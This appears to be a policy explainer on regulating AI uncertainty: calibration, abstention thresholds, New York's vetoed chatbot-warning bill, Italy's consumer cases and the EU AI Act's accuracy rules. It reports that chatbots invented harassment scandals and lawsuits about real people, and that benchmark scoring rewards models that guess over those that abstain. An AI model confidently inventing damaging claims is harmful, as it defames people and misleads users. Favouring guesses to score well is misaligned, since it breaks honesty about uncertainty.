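# Should regulation require AI systems to disclose or act on uncertainty?

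## What a rule about uncertainty could require

AI systems that read medical scans, score loan applicants or answer questions in text are sometimes wrong. Many can also produce an uncertainty estimate, which is a number or phrase for how likely a particular output is to be wrong. Developers can show that estimate to users, use it inside the system to decide when to withhold an answer, or ignore it. Regulators have to decide whether the law should make that choice for developers.

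Developers have some reason to ignore uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots in November 2025 what the letters PGGB stand for. Each gave a different wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues partly blame the way developers test models. Most public tests count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses outranks one that declines to answer when unsure. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, more than three quarters of the answers from OpenAI's o4-mini were wrong, but it still scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

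### Chance, ignorance and measurement error

Researchers call uncertainty from chance aleatoric and uncertainty from ignorance epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare the toss of a fair coin, which nobody can predict however much they know about coins, with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure about the word as about the toss, but can look the word up in a dictionary. One prediction can contain both kinds of uncertainty, as an example in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates. Someone who has tossed an unfamiliar coin only a few times does not know whether it is fair. More tosses would help them find out, but the next result would still be random.

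The source of the doubt matters most when a system is allowed not to answer. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source may be irrelevant if the system must decide immediately. If it can refuse or wait, someone can look for the missing knowledge. A radiologist who takes over a scan that the software could not read may see what it missed, or order another test. A loan officer is in a weaker position when taking over an application from someone the software gives a fifty-fifty chance of repaying. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty*, a study of such systems under UK law, that the officer has no better access to the future than the model has.

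Drafters would find it hard to define the two kinds of uncertainty in law, because specialists do not agree on them. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give an example that amounts to a coin with either two heads or two tails. Researchers who measure ignorance by how far the remaining possibilities disagree would call it maximal, while those who count the remaining possibilities would call it close to nil, since only two are left. The two kinds have also been hard to estimate separately. In experiments that Kirchhof and colleagues review, the two estimates rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Drafters also cannot safely define ignorance as whatever more data would remove, because *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some ignorance remains after any amount of the kind of data a system meets in use, yet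 disappears after a single observation of another kind.

In a chat, much of the uncertainty comes from what the user leaves out of the question. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that a follow-up question from the system then helps more than a confidence percentage. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) starts from the decision at stake. It measures uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker still expects after choosing the best available action, so two people with different things to lose may need different measures. For most purposes, a regulator can probably ignore the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and ask how likely an output is to be wrong. The regulator needs the distinction when specifying what should happen to a case after the system declines it.

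Some doubts cannot be expressed as probabilities. *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a physician wondering whether to document possible domestic abuse. More data might not resolve the doubt, because competent people can read the same situation differently and the professional norms are still changing. A rule requiring a percentage with every output would not address such doubts.

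A measured accuracy figure also has statistical error. Suppose a provider tests a system on 1,000 cases and it gets 100 wrong. The measured error rate is 10%, but a different 1,000 cases would have given a slightly different figure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard way to calculate this error. For an error rate *e* measured on *n* independent cases, the standard error is the square root of *e*(1 − *e*)/*n*, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. In this example, the interval runs from about 8.1% to 11.9%. If the provider had tested only 100 cases and found 10 errors, it would run from about 4% to 16%.

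The formula understates the margin of error when a test's cases come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the simple one. *New Report*, which the US standards agency NIST published in February 2026, also distinguishes accuracy on a test's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is usually what a buyer cares about. The margin is larger for the wider population, so two models that differ clearly on the test may not differ clearly across that population.

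More testing narrows the interval around the error rate but doesn't make any single answer safer. After a million test cases, a hospital would know the error rate almost exactly, and the system would still be wrong one time in ten, with nothing to indicate which answers were wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that a patient wants to know how reliable the result is in her own case, which an average doesn't show.

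### Calibration

An estimate for a single case is useful only if it comes from a calibrated system, meaning one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues illustrate calibration with the statistician Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain, and the same holds at every other percentage. An overconfident system is right less often than its stated confidence implies. There is dispute about how well calibrated current systems are.

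A legal standard that required only calibration would allow a system whose confidence estimates did not help users tell a safe answer from a doubtful one. The system with 100 errors in 1,000 cases, for example, could attach "90% confident" to every output and be perfectly calibrated over those cases. To be useful in individual cases, the system must also rank its answers, giving lower confidence to the ones more likely to be wrong. Engineers often correct miscalibration by rescaling a finished model's confidence scores, but the common forms of rescaling do not change this ranking, as Rabanser (2025) shows in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on systems that can decline to answer.

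### When answering pays

Abstention means withholding an answer because the system's uncertainty is too high. The abstention threshold, *t*, is the confidence level below which the system must abstain. The right threshold depends on how harmful an error would be, and Kalai and colleagues use a scoring rule that expresses this relationship exactly. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and abstaining earns 0.

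Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right. The expected score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering is better than abstaining, which scores 0 points, when this expected score is greater than 0. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* > 0. The two *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* − *t* > 0. A system therefore maximizes its expected score by answering only when its confidence exceeds *t*.

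At *t* = 0.75 the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, and at *t* = 0.9 it is 9. If a system is 80% confident, its expected score from answering with a penalty of 3 is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. With a penalty of 9, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should not. (The preprint of the same work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), mistakenly gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2; its own formula gives 3.) Some school examinations also penalise wrong answers to discourage blind guessing. The preprint lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE, and earlier versions of the American SAT, as examples.

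The idea of abstaining when uncertain is much older than language models. Rabanser traces it to a 1957 paper by Chow, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits Chow's 1970 paper. Chow's version sets a penalty of 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer and a fixed amount for abstaining. The system should answer when its chance of error is smaller than the penalty for abstaining.

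The formula also works in reverse. If a wrong answer does *L* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold *t* is *L*/(1 + *L*). Choosing *t* therefore means choosing how heavily to penalize an error, and a statute that requires "90% confidence" implicitly treats one error as cancelling nine right answers. Kalai and colleagues doubt that one penalty could fit every use, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. They note that OpenAI's guidance for its models only ranks the outcomes, with a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Every threshold between 0 and 1 is compatible with that ranking. Even within one use, the penalty may vary with the type of error. Rabanser gives the example of medical screening, where missing a disease is usually much worse than ordering an unnecessary follow-up test.

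A regulator should notice that the scoring rule simplifies by giving abstentions no penalty. In practice, abstaining leaves the case to a fallback, which may be a person, another test, a delay or nothing at all, and the fallback may have serious drawbacks. Suppose a wrong answer loses 9 points and the delay after an abstention loses 1. Answering is then better whenever *p* − 9(1 − *p*) is greater than −1, so the threshold for answering falls from 0.9 to 0.8. A worse fallback would lower it further.

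### Coverage and the errors that remain

Coverage and the error rate on answered cases describe a system that abstains. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong.

The same system makes 100 errors if it answers all 1,000 cases. If it declines the 200 cases it is least certain about, and those contain 60 of the errors, it answers 800 cases, so coverage is 80%. It gets 40 of those wrong, so the error rate on answered cases falls from 10% to 5%.

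The improvement depends entirely on the ranking. If the system had picked its 200 cases at random, it would have removed about 20 errors along with them, leaving 80 in 800, which is 10% again. The improvement also has a price, because 140 of the 200 withheld answers were right. Whether the trade is worth making depends on the cost of an error:

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Score if the system answers all 1,000 | Score if it declines 200 |
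|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 800 | 720 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 600 | 640 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 400 |

If the penalty for an error is no larger than the credit for a right answer, declining the 200 cases is worse than answering them. Declining them brings a modest gain when the penalty is 3 and a large one when it is 9. The system would have been right on 70% of these cases, so declining all of them is better than answering all of them once *t* is above 0.7.

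The error rate on answered cases also leaves out what happens to the other 200 people. If a human reviewer takes those cases and gets 10% of them wrong, that adds 20 errors and brings the total to 60, down from the original 100. If the reviewer gets 30% wrong, as the system would have, the total is back at 100, with the reviewer making 60 of the errors. If nobody takes the cases, 200 people get no answer, and the provider can still truthfully advertise a 5% error rate. A rule that set a maximum error rate without any requirement for coverage or fallback would permit all of these outcomes.

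### From a warning to a handover

Under EU law, the provider of an AI system develops or markets it, and the deployer uses it in its work. A hospital that buys scan-reading software is a deployer. The table lists the duties a rule could place on either of them, from weakest to strongest, and what each duty would produce for the 1,000 cases.

| Duty | Who must act | Who receives the information | Result for the 1,000 cases |
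|---|---|---|---|
| General warning: a fixed notice that outputs may be inaccurate | The provider writes it; the deployer keeps it on display | Everyone who uses the system | The same notice 1,000 times |
| Declared accuracy: measured performance of the whole system, in its label or instructions | The provider tests the system and publishes the result | The deployer, ideally before buying | One figure: 10% wrong, give or take 1.9 points |
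| Uncertainty estimate with each output | The provider builds it in; the deployer shows it | Whoever reads the output | 1,000 separate estimates |
| Uncertainty flag: a mark on an uncertain output, which the user still sees | The provider builds it; someone must set the level that triggers it | Whoever reads the output, in uncertain cases | 200 marked outputs and 800 plain ones |
| Abstention or handover: the system withholds the answer, or passes the case to a person | The provider builds the mechanism; the deployer supplies the fallback | The user learns that the system declined; the person taking over receives the case | 800 answers and 200 cases for the fallback |

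A general warning and a declared accuracy figure describe the system as a whole, so a user can't tell from either which cases are doubtful. A hospital can use accuracy figures to compare two products if both companies tested on similar patients. Regulators could require warnings and accuracy figures even for systems that estimate their own uncertainty badly, because neither depends on those estimates.

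A flag marking an output as uncertain carries less information than a numerical estimate, since it may not distinguish 55% from 74%. Requiring a flag is still more demanding, because somebody has to set a threshold in advance and so decide which doubts deserve attention, a judgement that an estimate leaves to the reader.

Sargeant and colleagues illustrate the difference between flagging and abstaining with a loan example. With a flag, which they call "selective friction", the loan officer always sees the software's prediction, and uncertain predictions carry a yellow mark. With abstention, the officer sees no prediction in uncertain cases and has to decide unaided. Sargeant and colleagues think the flag is easier to defend under UK law, partly because abstention may fall more heavily on some groups than on others. They leave open whether flags lead to better decisions. In both designs, the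 officer learns that a case is uncertain, but the applicant would learn this only if a rule separately required it.

A requirement to hand uncertain cases over to a person would put the heaviest burden on the deployer. The provider's engineers can make the software stop, but only the deployer can make sure that someone competent, with enough time, picks up the case. To work, the rule would also have to be worded to cover what the system does, whatever its instructions are. Otherwise a provider might comply nominally by writing a threshold into the model's instructions, and Moon found that small open models barely changed how often they abstained when the stated threshold rose.

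A legislature could require AI systems to disclose uncertainty, to act on it, or both, because a system can do one without the other. It may decline doubtful cases without showing anyone a confidence figure, or it may print a figure beside every output and still answer when its confidence is 30%.

Most of the argument is between four positions. Supporters of a general warning want providers to tell every user that outputs may be wrong and leave the checking to the user. Supporters of declared accuracy want providers to measure how well the whole system performs and publish the result with the product. Supporters of a duty to abstain or hand over want to bar a system from answering, or from acting alone, once its uncertainty passes a set level. Opponents of any specific mandate want to hold firms responsible for the risks of the systems they use and let each firm decide how to deal with uncertainty.

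## The case for a general warning that outputs may be wrong

A general warning is the lightest duty a legislature could impose. Its supporters argue that many people trust AI systems more than they should, and that a plain notice is the cheapest way to correct this. Their argument doesn't depend on the warning helping anyone pick out the wrong answers, which it can't do.

People easily misplace their trust in a language model because it writes about an invented lawsuit as fluently as about a real one, and often supplies names, dates and details that readers take as signs of checking. Someone who has never caught a chatbot in an error has little reason to suspect its answers. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026), a lawyer who handles reputation cases, expects more people to accept outputs without checking them as AI becomes more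 popular and trusted, and thinks they may do so whatever disclaimers they see. If so, a notice will become less effective as trust in AI grows, even though users will need it more.

A warning that outputs may be inaccurate takes a provider only a line of text, whereas declaring a 10% error rate requires it to assemble test cases, score the answers and defend the result. The warning is also true of any generative system. The Chinese developer DeepSeek told Italy's competition authority that nobody has found a way to eliminate false outputs completely, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers.

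ChatGPT shows users a warning on screen, while Grok has one only in its terms of service (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). A legal duty to show the warning on screen would make Grok's owner do what OpenAI already does voluntarily. It would also keep companies that admit their products make mistakes from looking less reliable than their rivals.

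### New York's bill and its veto

New York's legislature passed a bill requiring such a warning in 2026, and the governor vetoed it. The bill began with an article, City & State's *Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment* (2024). Someone had sent the news outlet a screenshot in which Meta's chatbot described a harassment scandal that never happened. Reporters then typed in the names of more than a dozen state legislators, each with the words "sexual harassment". For most of them, the chatbot invented similar allegations, along with investigations and punishments such as the loss of committee posts. In one story, a legislator resigned in a year when they held no office, and another was about a state senator who does not exist. Two of the legislators it falsely accused, Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly member Clyde Vanel, chaired the panels that handle AI bills.

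The phrasing of the question affected the chatbot's accuracy. When reporters asked directly whether anyone had accused a legislator of harassment, it often replied, correctly, that it could find nothing. A fixed notice would have been identical on true and false replies.

Meta defended itself by telling City & State, through a spokesperson, that it already gave users information inside the product about possible inaccuracies. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, wrote to Meta the day after the article appeared. Her staff had obtained similar results, including citations to nonexistent articles in major news outlets, and she asked what Meta disclosed to users about accuracy. Meta gave her much the same answer, according to City & State's *State AG demands answers about Meta AI chatbot's false accusations* (2024).

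The incident behind the bill therefore happened on a system whose owner, Meta, said it already warned people. Supporters can reply that a notice is meant to change what readers believe, regardless of what the model writes, and that the bill would have required a conspicuous notice, whereas Meta decided how prominent to make its own.

The New York Senate passed a first version of the bill in 2024, which did not become law, and a second by 60 votes to 1 in March 2025, according to Byte Back's *Analyzing New York's Generative AI Warnings Bill* (2025). Legislators then softened the second version. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S934A* (2025) contains the original wording, and the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), known as A3411-B, contains the final wording. Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026), a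 law firm's analysis, is the source for the original penalty.

| | Original bill | Bill as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A conspicuous warning "reasonably calculated to consistently apprise the user" | A clear and conspicuous notice on the user interface |
| Content | Outputs may be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate" | Outputs may be inaccurate |
| Systems covered | Any AI system whose primary function is to generate content | Self-supervised models that imitate their input data to generate text, images, video, audio or other content |
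| Civil penalty | $25,000 | Up to $1,000 per violation |

The duty would have fallen on the system's owner, licensee or operator, starting 90 days after the bill became law. Each user who did not get the notice would have counted as a separate violation. A company that left the notice off a service with 10,000 users in New York could therefore have faced a penalty of up to $10 million.

The Assembly passed the final text on 28 January 2026 and the Senate on 9 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 3411* (2025). Campbell describes the legislature's support as near-unanimous. Industry trade groups whose members include OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill, and state disclosure records show that Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied the governor on it.

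Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November 2026. She wrote that she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI", but called this bill's approach "inflexible" and "one-size-fits-all" because it required a notice on every generative system regardless of context. It would have covered artistic and expressive work that nobody takes as factual, and she thought it might conflict with federal protections for free speech.

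Her objections do not rule out a narrower bill. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reports that Hochul vetoed 21 bills in a batch of 61, including this one, and approved at least five others after legislators agreed to amend them next year. Vanel told Campbell that he had tried to write language flexible enough for different kinds of platform and hoped to reach a compromise with the governor's office when the legislature returns in 2027. He thinks the two sides may agree that some disclosure is important and differ only on how to do it.

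### Italy's cases under consumer law

Italy obtained similar notices without passing a new law. On 30 April 2026 the Italian Competition Authority (2026), which also enforces consumer protection law, announced that it had closed investigations into three chatbot companies: DeepSeek, the French developer Mistral, and the Turkish company behind NOVA AI. All three had agreed to warn users more clearly about false outputs.

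The authority relied on the ban on unfair commercial practices in Articles 20 to 22 of Italy's Consumer Code, according to The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*. A business can break those rules by omitting information a consumer needs to make an informed choice. The authority was concerned that users could not sensibly decide whether to rely on a chatbot, especially about health, money or law, without a clear warning that it might invent things. The rules implement an EU directive, so consumer authorities in other member states could try the same argument.

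According to GALA, DeepSeek had a notice before the investigation telling users that they were dealing with an AI system and that replies were "for reference only", but it was not in Italian. In a decision dated 16 December 2025, the authority accepted DeepSeek's commitments, which were due within 90 days. The company agreed to put a permanent banner in Italian below the box where users type, telling them to verify responses because they may contain inaccuracies. It also agreed to add a banner to the registration page and to translate its terms and conditions.

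DeepSeek made two further promises that go beyond a fixed notice. One was to show an extra banner in the conversation whenever a user asks about a sensitive subject such as law, medicine or finance. Because the topic triggers the banner, DeepSeek does not have to estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong. The banner marks subjects where an error could do more harm, but it does not help users tell a sound medical answer from a doubtful one.

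DeepSeek also promised to reduce false outputs. It would filter its training data more carefully, train the finished model further on specialised questions and answers, and give it access to current outside information, favouring reputable sources. GALA reports that the authority welcomed this combination of better information and better performance. The commitment describes methods, and a regulator can more easily check whether DeepSeek has used them than whether its answers have improved.

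Mistral agreed to show a disclaimer in the chat, along the lines of "Le Chat may make mistakes", and to make its terms easier to reach from its home page, login and registration pages, app store listings and chat window. An additional problem with NOVA AI was that users might have mistaken it for a single system of its own, when it is one interface for several companies' chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Its owner agreed to explain that NOVA AI gives access to these chatbots and does not combine or process their replies.

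The authority wanted people to see a warning before they bought or registered, and again while they were reading answers, so a sentence buried in the terms of service would not have been enough.

The authority imposed no fines and did not find that any company had broken the law, so it never had to prove its theory. The commitments bind only the three companies that made them. The Next Web reports that a company that failed to comply within 120 days would have faced a reopened case and a fine of up to about $11.6 million. In the DeepSeek case, Italy's communications regulator declined to give the opinion that the competition authority had requested. The regulator enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in Italy, and it said DeepSeek might be an intermediary service under that law. The competition authority disagreed, partly because DeepSeek's search function is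 optional and the chatbot can answer without looking anything up.

Case-by-case enforcement let the Italian authority fit the disclosure to the product, as it did with NOVA AI. Hochul's main complaint about the New York bill was that its disclosure could not be tailored in this way. But the bill would have applied to every company at once, including those no regulator has investigated yet.

### Breadth and warning fatigue

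The trade groups that opposed the New York bill made some arguments that would apply to almost any general warning and others that better drafting could answer. In *A 3411* (2026), a letter to Hochul dated 25 August, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) complained that the bill did not define key words. Some of its complaints were out of date, because legislators had removed two of the words it objected to, "consistently" and "inappropriate", more than a year earlier.

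Other complaints about the drafting still applied to the final text. It did not define "conspicuously", although New York's recent law on personalized pricing did define a clear and conspicuous disclosure. It also required a company to "display" a notice, which is hard to do in a phone call. American Fintech Council's *NY* (2026), a letter from a financial technology trade group, asked whether a voice system would have to speak the warning once at the start of a call or before every reply, which the bill could have settled with one more sentence.

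The bill's breadth was the more serious problem. NetChoice, another technology trade group, argued that the broad definition of AI would put warning labels on a huge range of products and businesses. The bill treated a chatbot that answers questions on any subject the same as a bank's customer service tool, and Troutman Pepper Locke read it as covering systems that only a company's own staff use. It also covered image and video generators, although it is hard to say what "inaccurate" would mean for a picture of something imaginary. The American Fintech Council suggested limiting any future bill to general-purpose systems and exempting internal tools and ordinary customer service. Limiting the bill to general-purpose systems would meet much of Hochul's objection, but the exemptions are harder to accept without conditions, since a bank's chatbot can give a customer a wrong answer about a loan.

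Both letters also predicted warning fatigue, meaning that people stop noticing a warning they see too often. CCIA compared the notice to the cookie banners on European websites and to the alarms on hospital equipment, which nurses learn to ignore. The comparison with alarms is weak because small print under a text box doesn't interrupt people's work as an alarm does. But users may stop noticing small print even sooner than nurses stop noticing alarms.

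The American Fintech Council also saw a risk that customers who took the warning seriously might distrust correct information about their account or their next payment. With the system that gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, a user who checks everything makes 900 unnecessary checks, while a user who checks nothing accepts 100 errors. Experiments on how people respond to warnings can show which kind of user is more common. The Council correctly complained that the notice gives no guidance about when caution is warranted, but a legislature could address that complaint with a more demanding rule as easily as with no rule.

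### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies say things. CCIA told Hochul that courts have allowed mandatory warning labels only where the science is incontrovertible, as with cigarettes, and that AI notices do not qualify. But the commentary it cited is about proposed warning labels for social media, whose effects on health are disputed. There is no comparable dispute about whether chatbots make mistakes. Meta conceded that they do when it responded to the invented harassment stories, and DeepSeek told the Italian authority that such errors were unavoidable. A notice that outputs may be inaccurate would probably pass even CCIA's strict test.

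The Supreme Court has set an easier test for some commercial disclosures. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court held that a state may require an advertiser to include purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

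*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) shows the limits of that permission. California had required unlicensed pregnancy centres to state, on site and in their advertising, that they had no medical licence. The Court ruled against the state, partly because the harm it cited was only hypothetical and partly because the notice could drown out a centre's own message.

A notice on a question-answering chatbot compares well with both cases. It is short and factual, it describes the company's own product, and New York can point to false accusations against named people. But *Zauderer* was about advertising, and a court might decide that a chatbot's answers are not commercial speech and apply a stricter test.

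A more recent comparison is New York's law on personalized pricing, which requires sellers to disclose when an algorithm set a price using the customer's personal data. A federal district court upheld the law, and the ruling was on appeal when Troutman Pepper Locke wrote about the AI bill. The pricing disclosure is clearly commercial speech because it accompanies a price, so the precedent would help New York less with AI systems, and least with those that produce stories or films.

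The constitutional objection is strongest against the bill's breadth. Someone who asks for a poem has no false belief for a notice to correct, so the state has little reason to require one. Hochul wrote only that the bill "may present" constitutional problems. A version limited to systems people use to look up facts would be much easier to defend, though drafters would have to decide how to treat chatbots that both write poems and answer medical questions.

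### When a notice protects the company

Warning users may also protect a company from lawsuits. The main American example is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT instead described a nonexistent lawsuit in which the group's founder accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling its money. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that the story was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

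Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* explains that the disclaimers helped OpenAI on two of them. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact, partly because Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. She also found that OpenAI was not at fault, because Walters had not shown what a careful publisher would have done differently and OpenAI had made substantial efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them. The third ground, which did not involve the disclaimers, was that Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damages.

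Walters had argued that the warnings should count against OpenAI. The *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not" before repeating a slander. It argued that a company that constantly reminds users of false outputs knows it is spreading them. But Cason required evidence that someone at OpenAI knew this particular output was probably false, and Walters had none, according to a commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank.

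Goldman thought the lawsuit was very weak but still saw a large implication in how disclaimers were treated. If disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, nobody can win such a claim against a company that displays them. A law requiring AI companies to display a notice might then also give every one of them a defence. The person harmed by a false statement would gain little from the notice, because it appears on someone else's screen.

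Supporters of a notice can answer that the facts in *Walters* were unusually favourable to OpenAI, as Tedone points out, because the only recipient knew the system's limits and did not believe the story. A court might rule differently if thousands of people had read the accusation and believed it. Supporters can add that OpenAI posted its disclaimers voluntarily, so the defence would remain available without a notice law.

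Google tried a similar defence in Delaware and has not yet succeeded. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI tools falsely accused him of rape and other crimes, and continued to do so after he complained. Google replied that its warnings about accuracy meant no reasonable person could have relied on the outputs. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the judge refused to dismiss the case at that stage (Adams, 2026). She wanted evidence of what the disclaimers said, how prominent they were and whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. She also noted that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood. Starbuck has yet to prove his allegations, and the disclaimers may still help Google.

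The Regional Court of Munich, however, rejected Google's argument that users could check its AI summaries themselves. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that the court issued a temporary injunction against Google over summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, partly because they contained claims that appeared in none of the linked sources. Google has said it will appeal.

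A legislature could require the notice but add a clause saying that displaying it does not reduce a company's liability. Without that clause, a company could argue in court that it had given the warning the legislature thought sufficient. The New York bill had no such clause, but Vanel could easily add one to the version he hopes to negotiate.

The reasoning in *Walters* may also be enough to make a cautious company prefer a general warning to an uncertainty estimate. OpenAI's notices showed that it knew ChatGPT made mistakes, but that was not enough to make it liable for one of them. If its software had recorded that the story about Walters was probably false and had shown it anyway, his lawyers would have had something closer to the evidence the judge asked for, though they would still have had to connect that record to a person at the company.

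## The case for declaring measured accuracy

Supporters of declared accuracy want providers to publish how well a system performed and in what conditions, then leave professionals to decide how to use it. A hospital that knows its scan reader misses one tumour in ten can ask a radiologist to recheck the scans the software clears. If the hospital knows only that outputs may be inaccurate, it can't judge whether rechecking is worth the radiologist's time.

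An accuracy figure also gives regulators a claim they can check, whereas no test result could contradict a notice that outputs may be inaccurate. If a provider declares that its system is wrong 10% of the time and an inspector finds errors in 25% of similar cases, the provider has to explain the difference.

The EU's AI Act takes this approach, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies it to medical devices. In both systems the provider usually runs the tests, so the usefulness of the declared accuracy depends heavily on what the provider chooses to measure.

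### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act directly requires accuracy only from systems it classes as high-risk, as Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues note in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), a legal and technical study of that duty. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, for example in education, employment or law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as an MRI scanner, that already needs outside approval under the safety laws listed in Annex I. The duty doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot like the one that invented scandals about New York legislators, unless someone builds it into a high-risk system.

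Providers still have time to prepare because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, an annotated copy of the law.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use.

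Under Article 13, those instructions must also give the accuracy that a buyer can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. For example, if a scan reader works less well on older scanners, its provider would have to say so. "When appropriate", the instructions must also include how the system performs for particular groups of people.

Article 13 requires the provider to tell deployers the system's accuracy. It does not entitle a patient or a job applicant to see that figure, even though they bear the consequences of an error. A hospital could pass the figure on to its patients, but Article 13 does not require it to.

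Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under Article 13, the instructions must describe any technical measures that help deployers interpret the outputs. An uncertainty estimate with each output could be one of those measures, and a provider could cite it as evidence of compliance. But Articles 13, 14 and 15 do not expressly require such an estimate, and they do not set a numerical level of accuracy.

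Recital 74 partly clarifies the word "appropriate", though recitals only guide the interpretation of an EU law and create no duties of their own. The recital ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a level that is acceptable today may become too low as competitors improve. It also urges providers to describe performance clearly and without misleading statements.

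The recital compares the task to legal metrology, the branch of law that keeps measuring instruments accurate. An inspector can test a shop's scales with a known weight, but most AI tasks have no equivalent reference. Under Article 15, the Commission must therefore encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone is developing them.

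Annex IV covers the technical file that a provider keeps to prove compliance. In it, the provider must state the overall accuracy it expects and the accuracy for specific groups of people, and explain why the chosen metrics suit the system. Most providers may assess their own compliance, so the file is the main evidence if a national authority later investigates. Authorities can fine a provider up to €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules. The file may also contain more than the deployer sees, because it must always include the figures for specific groups, while the provider has to give them to deployers only "when appropriate".

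### The missing accuracy standard

EU product laws usually set general requirements and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has officially adopted a standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply, though providers may also prove compliance in other ways. Standards for the AI Act are hard to write because the Act covers so many techniques and uses. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from the think tank CERRE, identifies that breadth as a central challenge in applying Articles 13 and 15.

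For a while, CEN and CENELEC planned a single standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the working group had a final version ready to send to the Commission in February 2026. By July, the same number belonged to a standard on transparency, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

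Accuracy now has a separate draft standard, prEN 18229-4. DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of that work to 4 August 2026 on its project page *AI trustworthiness framework*. The old number, prEN 18229-2, may confuse readers because DIN still lists it under the title "Accuracy and robustness" but describes its contents as requirements for transparency. DIN dates its draft edition to January 2027.

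CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to have the main AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Work on the accuracy standard began only in August 2026, so it has little chance of meeting that target. The draft standard on quality management attracted 1,288 comments and failed its first vote, in an enquiry that closed in January 2026, but CEN and CENELEC had published the finished standard by July. If the accuracy standard moves at a similar pace once experts have a draft, providers could have it before December 2027, though perhaps not long before.

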